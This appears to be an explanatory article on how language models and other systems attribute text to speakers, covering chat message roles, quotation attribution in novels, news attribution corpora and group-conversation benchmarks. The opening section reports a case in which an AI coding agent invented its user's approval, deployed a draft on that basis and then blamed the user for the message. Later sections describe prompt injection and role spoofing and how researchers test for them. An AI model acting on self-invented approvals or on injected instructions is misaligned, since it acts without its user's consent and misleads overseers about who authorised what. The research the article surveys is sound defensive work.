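# Do language models track who is speaking across long mixed-source contexts?

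## Speakers, sources and message roles

Speaker attribution is the task of deciding which person or source produced a given stretch of text. Newspaper readers do it when they distinguish a minister's words from the reporter's. Large language models, which write by repeatedly predicting the next piece of a text, have to do it too. A model receives its instructions, its user's requests, the web pages and emails it consults, and its own earlier replies as one sequence, called the context. Attribution matters more for a model than for a newspaper reader because only some of these sources have any authority over what the model does next. Computational linguists study who speaks in novels, news reports and group conversations, while security researchers study whether an outsider can plant text in a document and get a model to obey it.

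In January 2026, Claude mistook its own message for one from its user in Claude Code, a program from the AI company Anthropic in which the model edits files, runs commands and publishes software. In *The worst bug I’ve seen so far in Claude Code*, the programmer Gareth Dwyer (2026) describes asking for a preview of a draft article and a list of its five worst errors. Claude listed five typos, then wrote "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy", and published the draft with the typos. Dwyer had switched off the program's permission prompts, so Claude could deploy without anyone confirming it. When Dwyer asked whether it had done that, Claude answered "Ha, no that was your message!", corrected the errors and published again. In a milder case, Claude was searching for cheap flights and asked whether to run the search again for the missing routes. It answered its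 own question by saying it had done enough, and added, as if it were Dwyer, a plan to check the remaining routes by hand.

In April, Dwyer (2026) blamed the harness in *Claude mixes up who said what*. The harness is the software that assembles a model's context and runs the tools it calls. Dwyer thought the harness had labeled Claude's own internal text as the user's, which would explain why Claude answered so confidently. Readers objected that they had seen similar errors in other interfaces and with other models, including on ChatGPT's website, often when a conversation was near the context limit. Dwyer added their doubts to the article and left the cause open.

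The two explanations differ over how Claude's sentence was labeled in the context. If the harness was at fault, the sentence was labeled as a user message, and Claude correctly followed that wrong label when it said "that was your message". If the model was at fault, the sentence was labeled as the assistant's, and Claude attributed it to the user for some other reason, perhaps because "Please deploy" sounds like something a user would say. The screenshots Dwyer published don't show the label. A wrong label also wouldn't explain why Claude wrote an approval in the first place.

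Anthropic's release notes describe related faults in Claude Code. One was in the software, which treated messages from scheduled tasks and other programs as keyboard input, so they could approve a pending action. In another release, Anthropic changed notices about background tasks to state that no human input had occurred, so that Claude would not act on approvals nobody had given. This fix suggests that the model could also mistake an invented approval for a real one. Neither release note mentions Dwyer's case.

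### Speakers and authors

Writers have three main ways of putting one person's words into another person's text. Direct speech reproduces the words, usually inside quotation marks: *Tom said, "The van is late."* Indirect speech gives their content in the reporter's grammar: *Tom said that the van was late.* Free indirect speech drops the quotation marks and the verb of saying, and gives a character's words or thoughts in the narrator's grammar: *Tom looked at the clock. The van was late again, naturally, today of all days.* The last sentence of that example expresses Tom's exasperation in the narrator's past tense.

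In all these cases, the author who composed the text is not the speaker whose words or thoughts it conveys. One author can report many speakers, and a speaker can in turn report others. Direct speech is presented as the speaker's exact wording, but indirect speech is presented only as the gist, so a reader can't infer the exact wording from it. The reporter may also have softened, strengthened or misheard what was said.

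### From separate messages to one stream

Chat systems add their own label, the message role, and usually have five of them. The system role contains instructions from the company that operates the application, and the user role contains requests from the person using it. The assistant role contains the model's replies. The reasoning role contains the working notes that many models write before replying, and the tool output role contains the results when the model runs a search, opens a file or fetches mail. An embedded document is text for the model to read, such as a web page, an email or a file, as opposed to a request from its user. It often arrives as tool output, but a user can also paste one into a request.

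An application stores a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role and some content. A language model takes in a single sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words in numerical form, so a fixed set of formatting rules called the chat template converts the list into that sequence. For each message, the template writes an opening marker, the role name, the content and a closing marker, and it joins the results end to end. When it is the model's turn, the template opens a new message with the assistant's role name, and the model continues the sequence from there. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, describe this single stream as the model's "entire universe".

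The markers are special tokens, reserved symbols that ordinary text cannot produce. If a web page contains the visible spelling of a marker, the software that cuts text into tokens splits that spelling into several ordinary tokens. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* that any token's role is easy to establish by going back to the most recent special token that opened a message and reading the role name after it. A transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, needs only two layers to carry out this rule. Whether training leads a model to use it has to be tested, because cruder rules work almost as well on ordinary conversations. A model could guess the role from the form of the text, for example, since short requests mostly come from users and blocks of structured data mostly come from tools.

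A message role records the channel through which text arrived, which doesn't always identify the speaker, even when every label is correct. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes* gives two examples. In Anthropic's message format, tool results appear in a special type of block inside a message with the role "user", so the same role covers both a person's typing and a fetched web page. And when a user types something while Claude is still working, the application may, on most models, pass it on in a system message (the operator's channel) that attributes the words to the user.

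The instruction hierarchy is the rule that when instructions conflict, system messages outrank user messages, and user messages outrank tool output. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, found that for the model Qwen 3, the order in which conflicting lines appear can also affect the outcome. A model should treat tool output as information and not follow instructions in it. Anthropic therefore warns programmers never to paste retrieved documents into a system message, because doing so would give a stranger's text the operator's authority. Because they were trained to resist commands in tool results, two smaller models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, can mistake a genuine system message for untrusted text and ignore it when it comes directly after a tool result.

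Security researchers call those commands prompt injections, meaning instructions that someone places in an embedded document in the hope that the model will obey them. Ye and colleagues also apply the term to user messages that imitate a higher-ranking role. They attribute the success of such attacks to role confusion, in which a model treats text as coming from the source it resembles rather than its actual source.

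### A worked example

An invented case brings these terms together. Ruth works for a wholesaler and uses an office assistant, built on a language model, that can read her mail and change orders. The operator's system message tells the assistant to help staff with mail and orders and to be brief. Ruth asks it to summarise the latest email from Tom. The assistant calls the mail tool, and the tool returns this:

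> Ruth, Anil rang from the warehouse. His words were: "Mrs Hale told me to cancel Thursday's delivery. I think she has the wrong week." Can you ring him before noon? Tom

Mrs Hale is Anil's manager. Her order reaches the assistant in indirect speech, inside a direct quotation, inside an email, inside a tool result.

| Stretch of text | Speaker | Addressed to | Message role | Status for the assistant |
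|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help staff with mail and orders; be brief | The operator | The assistant | System | Instruction of the highest rank |
| Summarise Tom's email | Ruth | The assistant | User | Instruction, within the operator's limits |
| The call to the mail tool | The assistant | The mail tool | Assistant | Its own earlier output |
| Anil rang; can you ring him before noon? | Tom | Ruth | Tool output | News and a request to pass on to Ruth |
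| I think she has the wrong week | Anil, in Tom's quotation | Tom | Tool output | Anil's opinion, to report as his |
| Cancel Thursday's delivery | Mrs Hale, in Anil's report | Anil | Tool output | A reported order, to mention and not to carry out |

The template's special tokens mark the email as a single message, but they don't mark where Tom stops and Anil begins. Within the email, the model has only the cues a human reader has: quotation marks, verbs such as "said", pronouns and the meaning of the text. The "you" in Tom's last question, for example, means Ruth, although the assistant is reading it.

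A good summary would tell Ruth that Anil says Mrs Hale has ordered him to cancel Thursday's delivery, that Anil suspects a mix-up over the week, and that Tom would like Ruth to ring Anil before noon. A summary saying that Tom wants the delivery cancelled would misattribute the order. If the assistant cancelled the delivery itself, that would be a different and worse error. Mrs Hale may outrank Ruth at the wholesaler's, but the instruction hierarchy ranks message roles, not job titles. If Ruth reads the summary and tells the assistant to cancel, it can properly do so on her authority.

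Tom's email contains no prompt injection, because nobody wrote any of it for the assistant. If somebody added a line for the assistant to obey, that line would be a prompt injection. The assistant should still treat it like the rest of the email, because it would also arrive as tool output.

### Three senses of tracking

Whether the assistant "tracks" who is speaking in Tom's email depends on what one measures, and researchers measure three things.

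Researchers can test whether a model tracks sources by checking its answers. For example, a tester puts an email in the context, asks who ordered the cancellation it mentions, and marks the reply. Edelman and colleagues do this for message roles. They load a conversation, pick a few words that occur in it exactly once, and ask whether the message containing those words was a tool result. They then compare the model's preference for "yes" or "no" with the truth.

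As a model processes a context, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token at each layer. A role probe is a small classifier that uses these activations to identify which message role the model assigns to a token. Ye and colleagues trained their probes on ordinary web text, putting the same passages under each of five role labels so that the classes differed only in the label. Such a probe could show whether the assistant represents the order to cancel as tool output or as a user's request, but it has no category for a particular person such as Mrs Hale.

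Researchers can also look at how the model acts, by checking whether it carries out a task planted in its context. In one testbed, Edelman and colleagues draw the user's task and the planted task from the same pool of everyday jobs, such as forwarding an email or adding a meeting to a calendar. The planted task is as innocent as the real one, so the model's only reason to decline it is where it came from.

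How a model identifies a source, how it acts and what it says about the source can be inconsistent. Suppose the assistant cancels the delivery. Ye and colleagues point out that behaviour alone cannot show why: the model may have mistaken the command for Ruth's, or it may have identified the source correctly and ignored the hierarchy. Likewise, a model that ignores a planted command may have recognised its source, or may only have matched it to a kind of attack familiar from training, in which case its resistance can easily fail against new kinds of attack. A model's answers about sources can also mislead. Edelman and colleagues tested two models with planted text that included directions on what to reply if asked about its source, and the models then mostly named the right source for commands that had fooled them.

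In Dwyer's case, Claude acted on an approval that Dwyer never gave, and when Dwyer asked, it named the wrong speaker. The evidence is limited to Claude's action and its answer, because an outside user can't see its activations.

### Measures

Accuracy is the share of questions that a model or classifier gets right. Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the model carries out the injected instruction. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

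All of these measures need a baseline. Random guessing gets half of yes-or-no questions right on average, and if nine messages in ten come from the user, a classifier that always names the user is 90% accurate. Attack success rates need a baseline too, because a model may decline a planted task that it would also have declined from its user. Edelman and colleagues therefore ran the same tasks as both injections and user requests in part of AgentDojo, a test environment for agents. Claude Opus 5 carried out 29.7% of the tasks when they were injected and 28.6% when the user asked for them. The source of the request made almost no difference, although the first figure alone would suggest fair resistance to injections.

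AUROC averages a detector's performance over every possible alarm threshold, including thresholds that nobody could use. An agent reads far more harmless documents than hostile ones, and people soon ignore an alarm that goes off for one harmless document in ten. Edelman and colleagues therefore compare detectors only at thresholds where the false alarm rate is at most 1%.

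## Attributing quotations in novels and news

In Tom's email, the assistant had to work out from the text alone where Tom's words stopped and Anil's began. A novel presents the same problem thousands of times. Two people who independently mark the speakers in a work of fiction almost always agree, so researchers can grade a system's answers against theirs. Quotation attribution, which means speaker attribution for quoted speech in a narrative or news text, is therefore a good way to study which cues a system can use when no label identifies the speaker.

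### From quotation to character

Most systems work in four steps. They find the quotations, find the mentions (the names, descriptions and pronouns that refer to characters), link each quotation to a mention of its speaker, and link that mention to a character.

Finding quotations is easy where authors use quotation marks consistently. Sims and Bamman (2020), in *Measuring Information Propagation in Literary Social Networks*, tried treating everything between an opening and a closing mark as a quotation. In passages from 100 works of English fiction, this rule found 95% of the quotations, and 87% of what it returned was speech. The false positives included titles, scare quotes and words under discussion. A stray quotation mark could make the rule swap speech and narration in the text that followed. The rule also failed on books such as Joyce's *Ulysses*, where dashes introduce speech.

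The last step, linking the mention to a character, is much harder. Vishnubhotla, Hammond and Hirst (2022), in *The Project Dialogism Novel Corpus*, give the example of the first quotation in *Pride and Prejudice*: "My dear Mr. Bennet," said his lady to him one day. A simple rule can link the quotation to "his lady", but the system then has to work out that "his" refers to Mr Bennet and that his lady is his wife, Mrs Bennet. The relation between mentions of the same person is called coreference. Names can also mislead. In *The Age of Innocence*, "Archer" is Newland Archer and "Mrs. Archer" can be his wife May. Vishnubhotla, Rudzicz and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Automatic Quotation Attribution in Literary Novels*, found that merging people who share a surname was by far the most common error of this kind.

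Researchers classify quotations by how the narrator identifies the speaker. In an explicit quotation the narrator gives a name, as in "You must not be too severe upon yourself," replied Elizabeth. In an anaphoric quotation the narrator uses a pronoun or a description, as in he soon afterwards added: "How long did you say he was at Rosings?" The first "he" is Wickham, but the second is Colonel Fitzwilliam. In an implicit quotation the narrator doesn't identify the speaker. When Elizabeth asks Jane "But not before they went to Brighton?", the reader has to infer the speaker from the order of turns and from what she says, as in a transcript without speaker labels.

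### The Project Dialogism Novel Corpus

The standard test set is the Project Dialogism Novel Corpus, which Vishnubhotla and colleagues built from 22 complete English-language novels with 35,978 quotations. Earlier English collections had a few thousand at most. Two literature students annotated each novel separately and then settled their disagreements. They recorded each quotation's speaker, listeners and type, and whom each mention inside it refers to. About 37% of the quotations are implicit, 33% explicit and 29% anaphoric, but the mix varies by author. In *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* 84% are explicit, compared with 12% in Dostoevsky's *The Gambler*.

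Two existing systems were tested on the corpus in 2022. One applies hand-written rules in order, starting with the most reliable. An early rule looks for a quotation next to a speech verb and a mention of a character. A later one treats the conversation as two people taking turns and picks whoever spoke two quotations earlier. The other system, BookNLP, is a widely used program for analysing books that relies on a small neural language model. The rule-based system identified 62% of speakers correctly, and BookNLP 63%.

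Both systems were at least 94% accurate on explicit quotations and below 50% on the other two types. The low scores on anaphoric quotations (48% and 46%) are more revealing, because the narrator does refer to the speaker in these. The systems could often find the "she" in "she said" but not identify the character it referred to. Some of the groups of mentions that BookNLP treated as one character contained no name, and others included both "herself" and "his".

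Vishnubhotla, Rudzicz and colleagues followed this up in 2023 by measuring the steps separately. BookNLP alone attributed 40% of quotations correctly. Accuracy rose to 62% when they restricted it to mentions that it could tie to a known character, a version they called BookNLP+. They then trained BookNLP+ on the corpus itself. Its accuracy reached 78% when the test quotations came from the same novels as the training quotations, but 68% on novels it had not trained on, where it got only 53% of the anaphoric and implicit quotations right. Some of what it had learned therefore applied only to particular books. Later comparisons avoid this problem by holding out whole novels.

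### Direct and joint scoring

*Fast and Accurate Quotation Attribution in Literary Texts* (Michel, Attali and Epure, 2026) reports the best published scores on the corpus. The system uses an encoder, a language model that reads a passage and returns a list of numbers for each token instead of writing text. It represents each quotation and each mention by the numbers for its first and last tokens. A small network then scores each pair of quotation and mention, and the system picks the mention with the highest score for each quotation.

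During training, the system adjusts itself to reduce a quantity called the loss. For a quotation *q*, with *s(q, m)* as the score of mention *m*, the loss is

> L(q) = log Σ exp(s(q, m)) over all candidate mentions − log Σ exp(s(q, m)) over the correct mentions

A passage often refers to the speaker more than once, so several mentions can be correct. In the example that Michel and colleagues use, a man called Sarrasine cries "You would kill me" when he sees a woman grow pale. Suppose the candidates "Sarrasine", "her" and "me" have scores of 2, 1 and 0. "Sarrasine" and "me" both refer to the speaker. The exponentials of the three scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, and those for the two correct mentions add up to 8.39. The loss is the difference between the logarithms of these sums, 2.41 and 2.13, or about 0.28. If training lowers the score of "her" from 1 to 0, the loss falls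 to 0.11.

The loss would be the same if "me" had scored 2 and "Sarrasine" 0. The system can therefore learn to pick whichever correct mention is easiest to recognise, and in practice it tends to pick names. In a test on other fiction, it picked a name 64% of the time, while BookNLP picked a name 23% of the time and mostly picked pronouns. Picking a name helps because the next step, linking the mention to a character, is error-prone, and names are easier to link than pronouns.

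Direct scoring, the usual method, runs the encoder once for every quotation. Joint scoring cuts the novel into overlapping segments, runs the encoder once on each, and scores all the quotations in a segment against all its mentions. The loss for a segment is the average of its quotations' losses, so the same representations must work for every speaker in it. The speaker chosen for one quotation does not affect the scores for the next, and the method has no explicit rule about turn-taking. With segments of 2,000 tokens, the encoder takes about 0.4 seconds per novel under joint scoring and 11 seconds under direct scoring, after BookNLP has found the mentions.

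The table gives accuracy in per cent. Llama-3-8b is a general language model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. It was not trained on the corpus and was prompted to name the speaker of every quotation in a passage. The BookNLP+ figures come from a 2024 version with a better encoder and a wider context than the original.

| System | Context in tokens | Overall | Explicit | Anaphoric | Implicit |
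|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BookNLP+ | 200 | 78.5 | 98.6 | 70.2 | 66.4 |
| Llama-3-8b | 4,096 | 89.8 | 94.9 | 93.1 | 81.8 |
| Direct scoring | 2,000 | 92.6 | 98.9 | 91.6 | 86.9 |
| Joint scoring | 500 | 92.7 | 98.8 | 91.6 | 86.9 |
| Joint scoring | 2,000 | 94.5 | 99.3 | 95.5 | 89.3 |

Explicit quotations, where the narrator names the speaker, were close to solved in 2022, so nearly all the progress since then has been on the other two types. Llama-3-8b did much better than BookNLP+ on those two types but worse on explicit quotations. The best system still misattributes about one in nine implicit quotations.

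Joint scoring accounts for a small part of the rise from 78.5% to 94.5%, since direct scoring with the same encoder and context already reaches 92.6%. The comparison with Llama-3-8b also needs care, because the encoders were trained on thousands of quotations from the other novels in the corpus, while Llama-3-8b was only prompted.

### Longer context and distant mentions

A longer context helped mainly with quotations whose speaker the narrator does not name. When Michel and colleagues lengthened the segments from 500 to 2,000 tokens, joint scoring gained 3.9 points on anaphoric quotations, 2.4 on implicit ones and half a point on explicit ones. Direct scoring gained less overall, rising from 91.2% to 92.6%, and most of that gain came by 1,000 tokens. Longer segments help partly because the system can only choose a mention that is in the segment. At 2,000 tokens, 2% of quotations had no usable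 mention of their speaker, compared with 20% in earlier work by the same group.

The choice of candidates mattered more than the context length. At 1,000 tokens, joint scoring reached 85.0% with only names as candidates and 93.5% when pronouns and descriptions were added. Coreference errors had limited older systems, so some researchers had dropped pronouns, but including them helped once the encoder was stronger and had more context.

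To find out why joint scoring does better, Michel and colleagues measured how much more alike the representations of two mentions of the same character were than those of mentions of different characters, at various distances. ModernBERT, the encoder they started from, already separated same-character pairs from different-character pairs before any training on quotations, and the separation grew with distance. But it could not yet match quotations to speakers. Direct training enabled it to do this but reduced the separation at longer range, where mentions of different characters became more alike. Joint training preserved more of the separation. Accuracy was also higher where quotations were closer to mentions of their own speakers than to mentions of other characters (a rank correlation of 0.85).

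This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is correlational. Nobody altered the representations to see whether accuracy changed, and the analysis used the test novels from only one of the five splits of the corpus. The "long range" is also short compared with a novel. The pairs of mentions were at most 300 tokens apart, and a 2,000-token segment covers a few pages, while the novels average almost 80,000 tokens. The encoder doesn't need to carry information about a character from one chapter to the next, because BookNLP's groups of mentions and a list of characters that the researchers supply link those mentions across the novel.

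### Have the models memorised the novels?

The novels in the corpus are famous and free to read online. A language model that had memorised *Emma* could name the speaker of a line without using the passage it was given. The annotators' answers are also public, so the model could have seen those too. In *Evaluating LLMs for Quotation Attribution in Literary Texts*, Michel, Epure and colleagues (2024) checked Llama-3-8b for both problems.

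To test whether the model had memorized the books, the researchers changed the speaker's name throughout a passage. In an excerpt from *Persuasion*, for example, Captain Wentworth became Captain Stone. The prompt gave the title and author, told the model that it had seen the book in training, and asked for the true speaker. The passage contained only "Stone", so an answer of "Wentworth" would have to come from memory. For *Pride and Prejudice*, the model gave the original name 23% of the time and the substitute 59% of the time. It gave the original name at most 27% of the time on any novel.

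They then compared these rates with the model's accuracy on each novel. Accuracy had almost no correlation with how often the model gave the original name (0.09) and a moderate correlation with how often it gave the substitute (0.52). Memory did correlate with accuracy on explicit quotations (0.34), although these need memory least.

The check for leaked answers compared Llama-3-8b's accuracy on the original 22 novels with its accuracy on six added to the corpus in June 2023, three months after the model's training data ends. It scored 88.5% on the newer novels and 90.6% on the original 22. (The 89.8% in the table is a later recalculation.) If the model had seen the older answers, they had helped it little. A statistical test also found no sign that the older annotations were more familiar to the model, but with only six pairs of novels, the test could easily have missed a modest effect.

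Finally, the researchers annotated a novel published after the cutoff, Katie Rush's *Dark Corners*. Llama-3-8b got 97.9% of its speakers right, and the larger Llama-3-70b made 3 mistakes in 1,442 quotations. This is good evidence that a language model can attribute quotations in a book it has never seen. It is weaker evidence about the classics, because *Dark Corners* is an easy book. BookNLP+ scored 98.5% on it, so Llama-3-8b lost the 12-point lead it had over BookNLP+ on the original novels. Some of that lead could still come from memory. The test with changed names is better evidence on that point, and it suggests that the model sometimes draws on memory but relies more often on the passage.

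Nobody has published the same check for ModernBERT, the encoder used in joint scoring. The test novels were not in its training on quotations, but they may have been in its pretraining data. Memorization would help it less directly, because it has to choose a mention from the passage and can't generate a name.

### Voice as a cue

Readers also recognise characters by the way they talk. Michel, Epure and colleagues (2024) tested this cue in *Distinguishing Fictional Voices*, using programs designed to detect whether two texts have the same author. They pooled a character's lines from one chapter and compared them with each character's pooled lines from the rest of the novel. The best program achieved an AUROC of 0.816, while one trained to ignore topic and compare only style scored 0.581. The results suggest that most characters have a recognisable voice, at least if what they talk about counts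 as part of it.

When the researchers instead compared a character's pooled lines with single quotations, no program scored above 0.551, barely better than chance. They doubt people would do much better without the surrounding story.

An earlier result looks more favourable to voice. Vishnubhotla, Hammond and Hirst trained a classifier on each novel's explicit quotations and tested it on the rest. It got 59% right on average, and 75% in *The Age of Innocence*, where the rules and BookNLP got about 45% of all quotations right. But the classifier could also use the narrator's introductory phrase and the characters mentioned in the quotation, so its accuracy can't all be attributed to style. Information about characters seems to work better as a supplement to context. *GraphLit* (2026), by Michel, Epure and colleagues, adds a learned profile of each character to the scoring of mentions, and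 that system reached 86.5% on the corpus.

If the same is true outside fiction, one sentence that sounds like a particular person is weak evidence that the person wrote it. A model would need to rely on the surrounding text, including any label.

### What the scores assume

Every system in the table had help that a reader of a new book would not have. The researchers gave each one the annotators' list of characters and all their names, and no system had to find the quotations itself. For the encoders, the researchers also used the list to clean up BookNLP's output, discarding any group of mentions that did not match exactly one character. The main scores exclude minor characters, who speak roughly 9,000 quotations. Joint scoring attributed 92.3% of those quotations correctly.

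Michel, Attali and Epure ran a more realistic test, in which the systems had no list of characters. They used LitBank, a collection of 2,000-token openings from 100 books, for which Sims and Bamman had annotated 1,765 quotations. They used an F1 score to compare each system's grouping of quotations by speaker with the true grouping. BookNLP scored 68.1, direct scoring 72.6 and joint scoring 77.5. Because 77.5 is an F1 score and 94.5 is an accuracy, the gap between them does not show how much the list helps. Even with perfect coreference, joint scoring reached only 81.3, which leaves much room for improvement.

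Results from other languages are harder to interpret. Yan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Speakers and Addressees of Quotations in Novels with Prompt Learning*, used 8,144 quotations from Jin Yong's Chinese novel *The Legend of the Condor Heroes*. A small model they trained for the task named 95.1% of speakers correctly, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 named 87.6% correctly after seeing a few examples. However, the training and test quotations came from the same novel, and 99% of the quotations had a phrase that signals speech, so the test was unlike attributing implicit quotations in a new book.

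GPT-3.5 scored only 32% on an English collection. Yan and colleagues attribute this mainly to annotation rules the model had not seen. The collection records the speaker as a specific mention in the text, so a model that correctly answers with a name may lose the point if the annotators marked "he".

GPT-3.5 and the Llama-3 models are also far weaker than the leading models of late 2026, so their error rates are a poor guide to how a current assistant would handle the same passages. Llama-3-70b's near-perfect result on *Dark Corners* suggests that size alone removes many of the mistakes, at least in an easy book.

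### Reported speech in the news

The tests on novels cover only direct speech, but journalists report most of what people say without quotation marks. *PARC 3.0* (Pareti, 2016) presents 19,712 attributions from *Wall Street Journal* articles, each divided into a source, a cue and the content. In "Anil thinks she has the wrong week", the source is "Anil", the cue is "thinks" and the rest is the content. Of the attributions, 72% are indirect, 14% are direct and 14% are mixed, with quotation marks around only part of the content.

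Without quotation marks, a system has to find where the reported content begins and ends before it can attribute it to a source. Searching for names would miss most sources, since only 40% of them are names, and almost 8% of the attributions state no source, as when a journalist writes "reportedly". A fixed list of speech verbs would not be enough, because the cues include 527 different verbs, such as "shrug", and 40% of these verbs occur only once. Reports within reports make up over 20% of attributions in the articles where annotators looked for them.

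Pareti also built a system that extracts all three parts. When it had to find everything itself, 78% of the attributions it returned matched the annotation exactly, and it found 65% of those in the corpus. These figures depend on the quality of the annotation, and Newell, Margolin and Ruths showed in *An Attribution Relations Corpus for Political News* that it has large gaps. Their annotators re-annotated 56 of the same articles. They estimate that the original corpus contains about 42% of the attributions the new annotators found, while the new annotators found 94% of the original ones. A system is therefore penalized for finding a genuine attribution that the corpus lacks, and a system trained on the corpus learns to overlook similar cases.

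Newell and colleagues built a corpus, PolNeAR, from 1,028 articles by seven publishers about the 2016 American presidential campaign. When about a third of it was annotated, they counted one attribution for every 32 words, compared with one for every 69 in PARC 3.0. They left out reports within reports. *FRACAS* (2023) covers direct, indirect and mixed quotations in 1,676 French newswire texts, and *FactAppeal* (2025) records the type of source, such as an expert or a witness, that a news article relies on for a factual claim.

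Newell and colleagues also had to decide what counts as a source. In "Shell's press release boasted exceptional earnings", the source could be the company or the document, and the earlier guidelines allowed either. Newell and colleagues told annotators to choose the person or organisation behind the words wherever the sentence allows it, and to name the document only when it does not. The same ambiguity arises when an assistant fetches a press release, and the tool output role does not resolve it.

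## Keeping speakers apart in group conversations and long histories

Transcripts of meetings and group chats usually put a name in front of every turn, so a model only has to read the name to tell who said a line. The task gets harder when names are missing or wrong, when people talk at once, or when a conversation grows so long that software condenses it before the model sees it.

### Labels, overlaps and addressees

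Some transcripts list the turns without identifying the speakers. Others use placeholders such as "Speaker1", which show which turns share a speaker but not who that speaker is. *MP-Bench* (2026), a test for voice agents in group conversations, checked its generated dialogues by asking a model to restore the speakers' names, once from the unlabeled turns and once from turns with placeholders.

In a transcript of recorded speech, software often assigns the speaker labels and can get them wrong. One program divides the recording by voice, a step called diarization, and another turns the speech into words. *M3-SLU* (Kwon, Kang and colleagues, 2025) tested several such combinations, using an error rate that counts even a correctly transcribed word as an error if it appears under the wrong speaker. The best combination of freely available programs made about 16 errors per 100 words on two-person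 conversations, 38 on business meetings, and 60 on dinner parties, where guests talk over one another far from the microphones.

Transcripts also rarely record whom a speaker is addressing. If someone in a group of six says "Can you send her the file?", a reader has to work out who "you" is from who spoke last, who has the file and who answers.

### What was said and who said it

M3-SLU contains 12,873 questions about recordings of one to three and a half minutes. More than half come from two-person conversations, and the rest from business meetings, dinner parties and the television series *Friends*. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the questions from correct transcripts, and human annotators removed the faulty ones. In one task, the model gives a short phrase to answer a question about what a speaker said. In the other, it decides whether two remarks or actions came from the same person. The table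 gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Input | Model | What was said | Same speaker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct transcript | Llama 3.1 (8B) | 95.8 | 57.9 |
| Correct transcript | Mistral (7B) | 87.2 | 54.1 |
| Automatic transcript | Llama 3.1 (8B) | 78.6 | 56.2 |
| Automatic transcript | Mistral (7B) | 76.7 | 54.9 |
| Automatic transcript | Mistral (24B) | 80.7 | 65.4 |
| Audio | Voxtral (24B) | 83.8 | 51.7 |
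| Audio | Qwen3-Omni (30B) | 77.6 | 57.6 |
| Audio, 100 questions only | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41 | 54 |

On the same-speaker questions, most of these models did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. Kwon and colleagues conclude that current models follow the content of a conversation but can't reason about who said what. Errors in processing the audio can't fully explain the low scores, because Llama got only 57.9% even with correct transcripts that label the speaker of every turn. To answer, it had to find the two lines paraphrased in the question and compare their speaker labels.

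The text models are small, though. On the same automatic transcripts, the larger version of Mistral scored about ten points higher than the smaller one, but nobody tested the larger version on the correct transcripts. The high scores for content also don't necessarily show that a model tracks speakers. If only one person in a conversation orders a pizza, a model can output what that person ordered without identifying who spoke.

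Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *HEAR Who Said What*, tried to find where such errors arise. They wrote about 2,400 multiple-choice questions on 887 clips of meetings, broadcasts and everyday conversations. The average clip lasts 93 seconds and has four speakers. Some questions test only whether a model can tell voices apart, for example by counting the speakers. Others require it to match a voice to a sentence, or to reason about speakers, for example by finding another sentence said by the speaker of a given one. As in M3-SLU, none of the questions are about whom a speaker is addressing.

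Every question has five options, so guessing gets 20% right. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the right voice for a sentence 94.1% of the time and the right sentence for a voice 86.4% of the time, but counted the speakers correctly only 68.4% of the time. Most open models were close to 20% on these tasks. Six of the leading models did worse when the answer depended on overlapping speech.

For every reasoning question, Lee and colleagues also made an edited clip, using synthetic speech to put one sentence into another person's voice. The words and their order stayed the same, but the right answer changed. Suppose one speaker says "I'll book the room" and later "It holds twelve", and the edited clip gives the second sentence to a different speaker. Anyone who saw only the words would still guess that one person said both, because the change can be detected only from the voice.

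The next table shows the percentage of correct answers to questions about which sentences the same person said. The researchers trained the A2R model themselves.

| Model | Original clip | Original and edited clip both right |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.2 | 47.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.9 | 40.5 |
| GPT-4o audio | 80.0 | 15.7 |
| Step-Audio-R1 | 71.4 | 5.4 |
| Qwen3-Omni Instruct | 59.5 | 8.6 |
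| A2R | 91.6 | 70.8 |
| Random guessing | 20.0 | 4.0 |

When Gemini 3.1 Pro was right about the original clip, it was right about the edited one only half the time. Lee and colleagues conclude that the models guess the speaker from what is said and neglect the voice. Gemini could match voices to sentences when a question required nothing else, which fits this conclusion. The editing may have caused some of the errors, because a synthetic sentence might not quite match the speaker's real ones. To limit this, the researchers discarded clips in which the copied voice was too unlike the original or a listener could not confirm the speaker.

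A2R suggests that training can correct much of the problem. The researchers trained Qwen3-Omni Instruct on about 60,000 questions, many about clips with swapped voices, and rewarded it for writing an accurate transcript with speaker labels before it answered. When they left the swapped clips out of the training data, the share of reasoning pairs the model got entirely right fell from 60% to 43%.

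In a text, a written label identifies the speaker as a voice does in speech, even when the words seem unlikely for that person. A model that goes by content instead will usually be right, but it will be wrong when one person says something that sounds like another. Claude may have made this kind of mistake in Dwyer's case. However, HEAR tests only speech, so it can't show that models also favor content over written labels.

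### Group dialogue as text

In *GroupChat-Bench*, Kim, Yang and colleagues (2024) built a text-only test, which they have since updated with models from 2025 and 2026. They took the scripts of five seasons each of *Friends*, *The Big Bang Theory* and *The Office* and kept only the dialogue and the speakers' names, so each series reads like a group chat of about 350,000 tokens. A model goes through the scenes in order and answers one multiple-choice question per scene, such as who Rachel's boyfriend was on a certain date, from what it has seen so far. For a fifth of the questions, the dialogue so far does not contain the answer, so the correct choice is "I don't know".

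These scripts were probably in the models' training data, so Kim and colleagues normally gave the characters new names. They also tested *Friends* with the original names and with names swapped between characters, such as Joey and Monica. Compared with new names, the original names raised accuracy by 1 to 4 points and swapped names lowered it by 1 to 3, depending on how the program selected passages from the history. As with the novels, the models relied partly on memory from training but mostly on the text.

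No method of selecting passages reached 80% accuracy. When the researchers supplied exactly the scenes that contained the evidence, the models still answered only 77% to 86% of the questions correctly, although they had little to read and every line had the correct speaker's name. Adding a list of facts about the characters' relationships raised accuracy to between 91% and 97%, but the researchers had generated about half the questions from those same facts, so the list nearly supplied the answers. Many questions are about relationships and events, so the errors that remained with the right scenes may have had little to do with confusing speakers.

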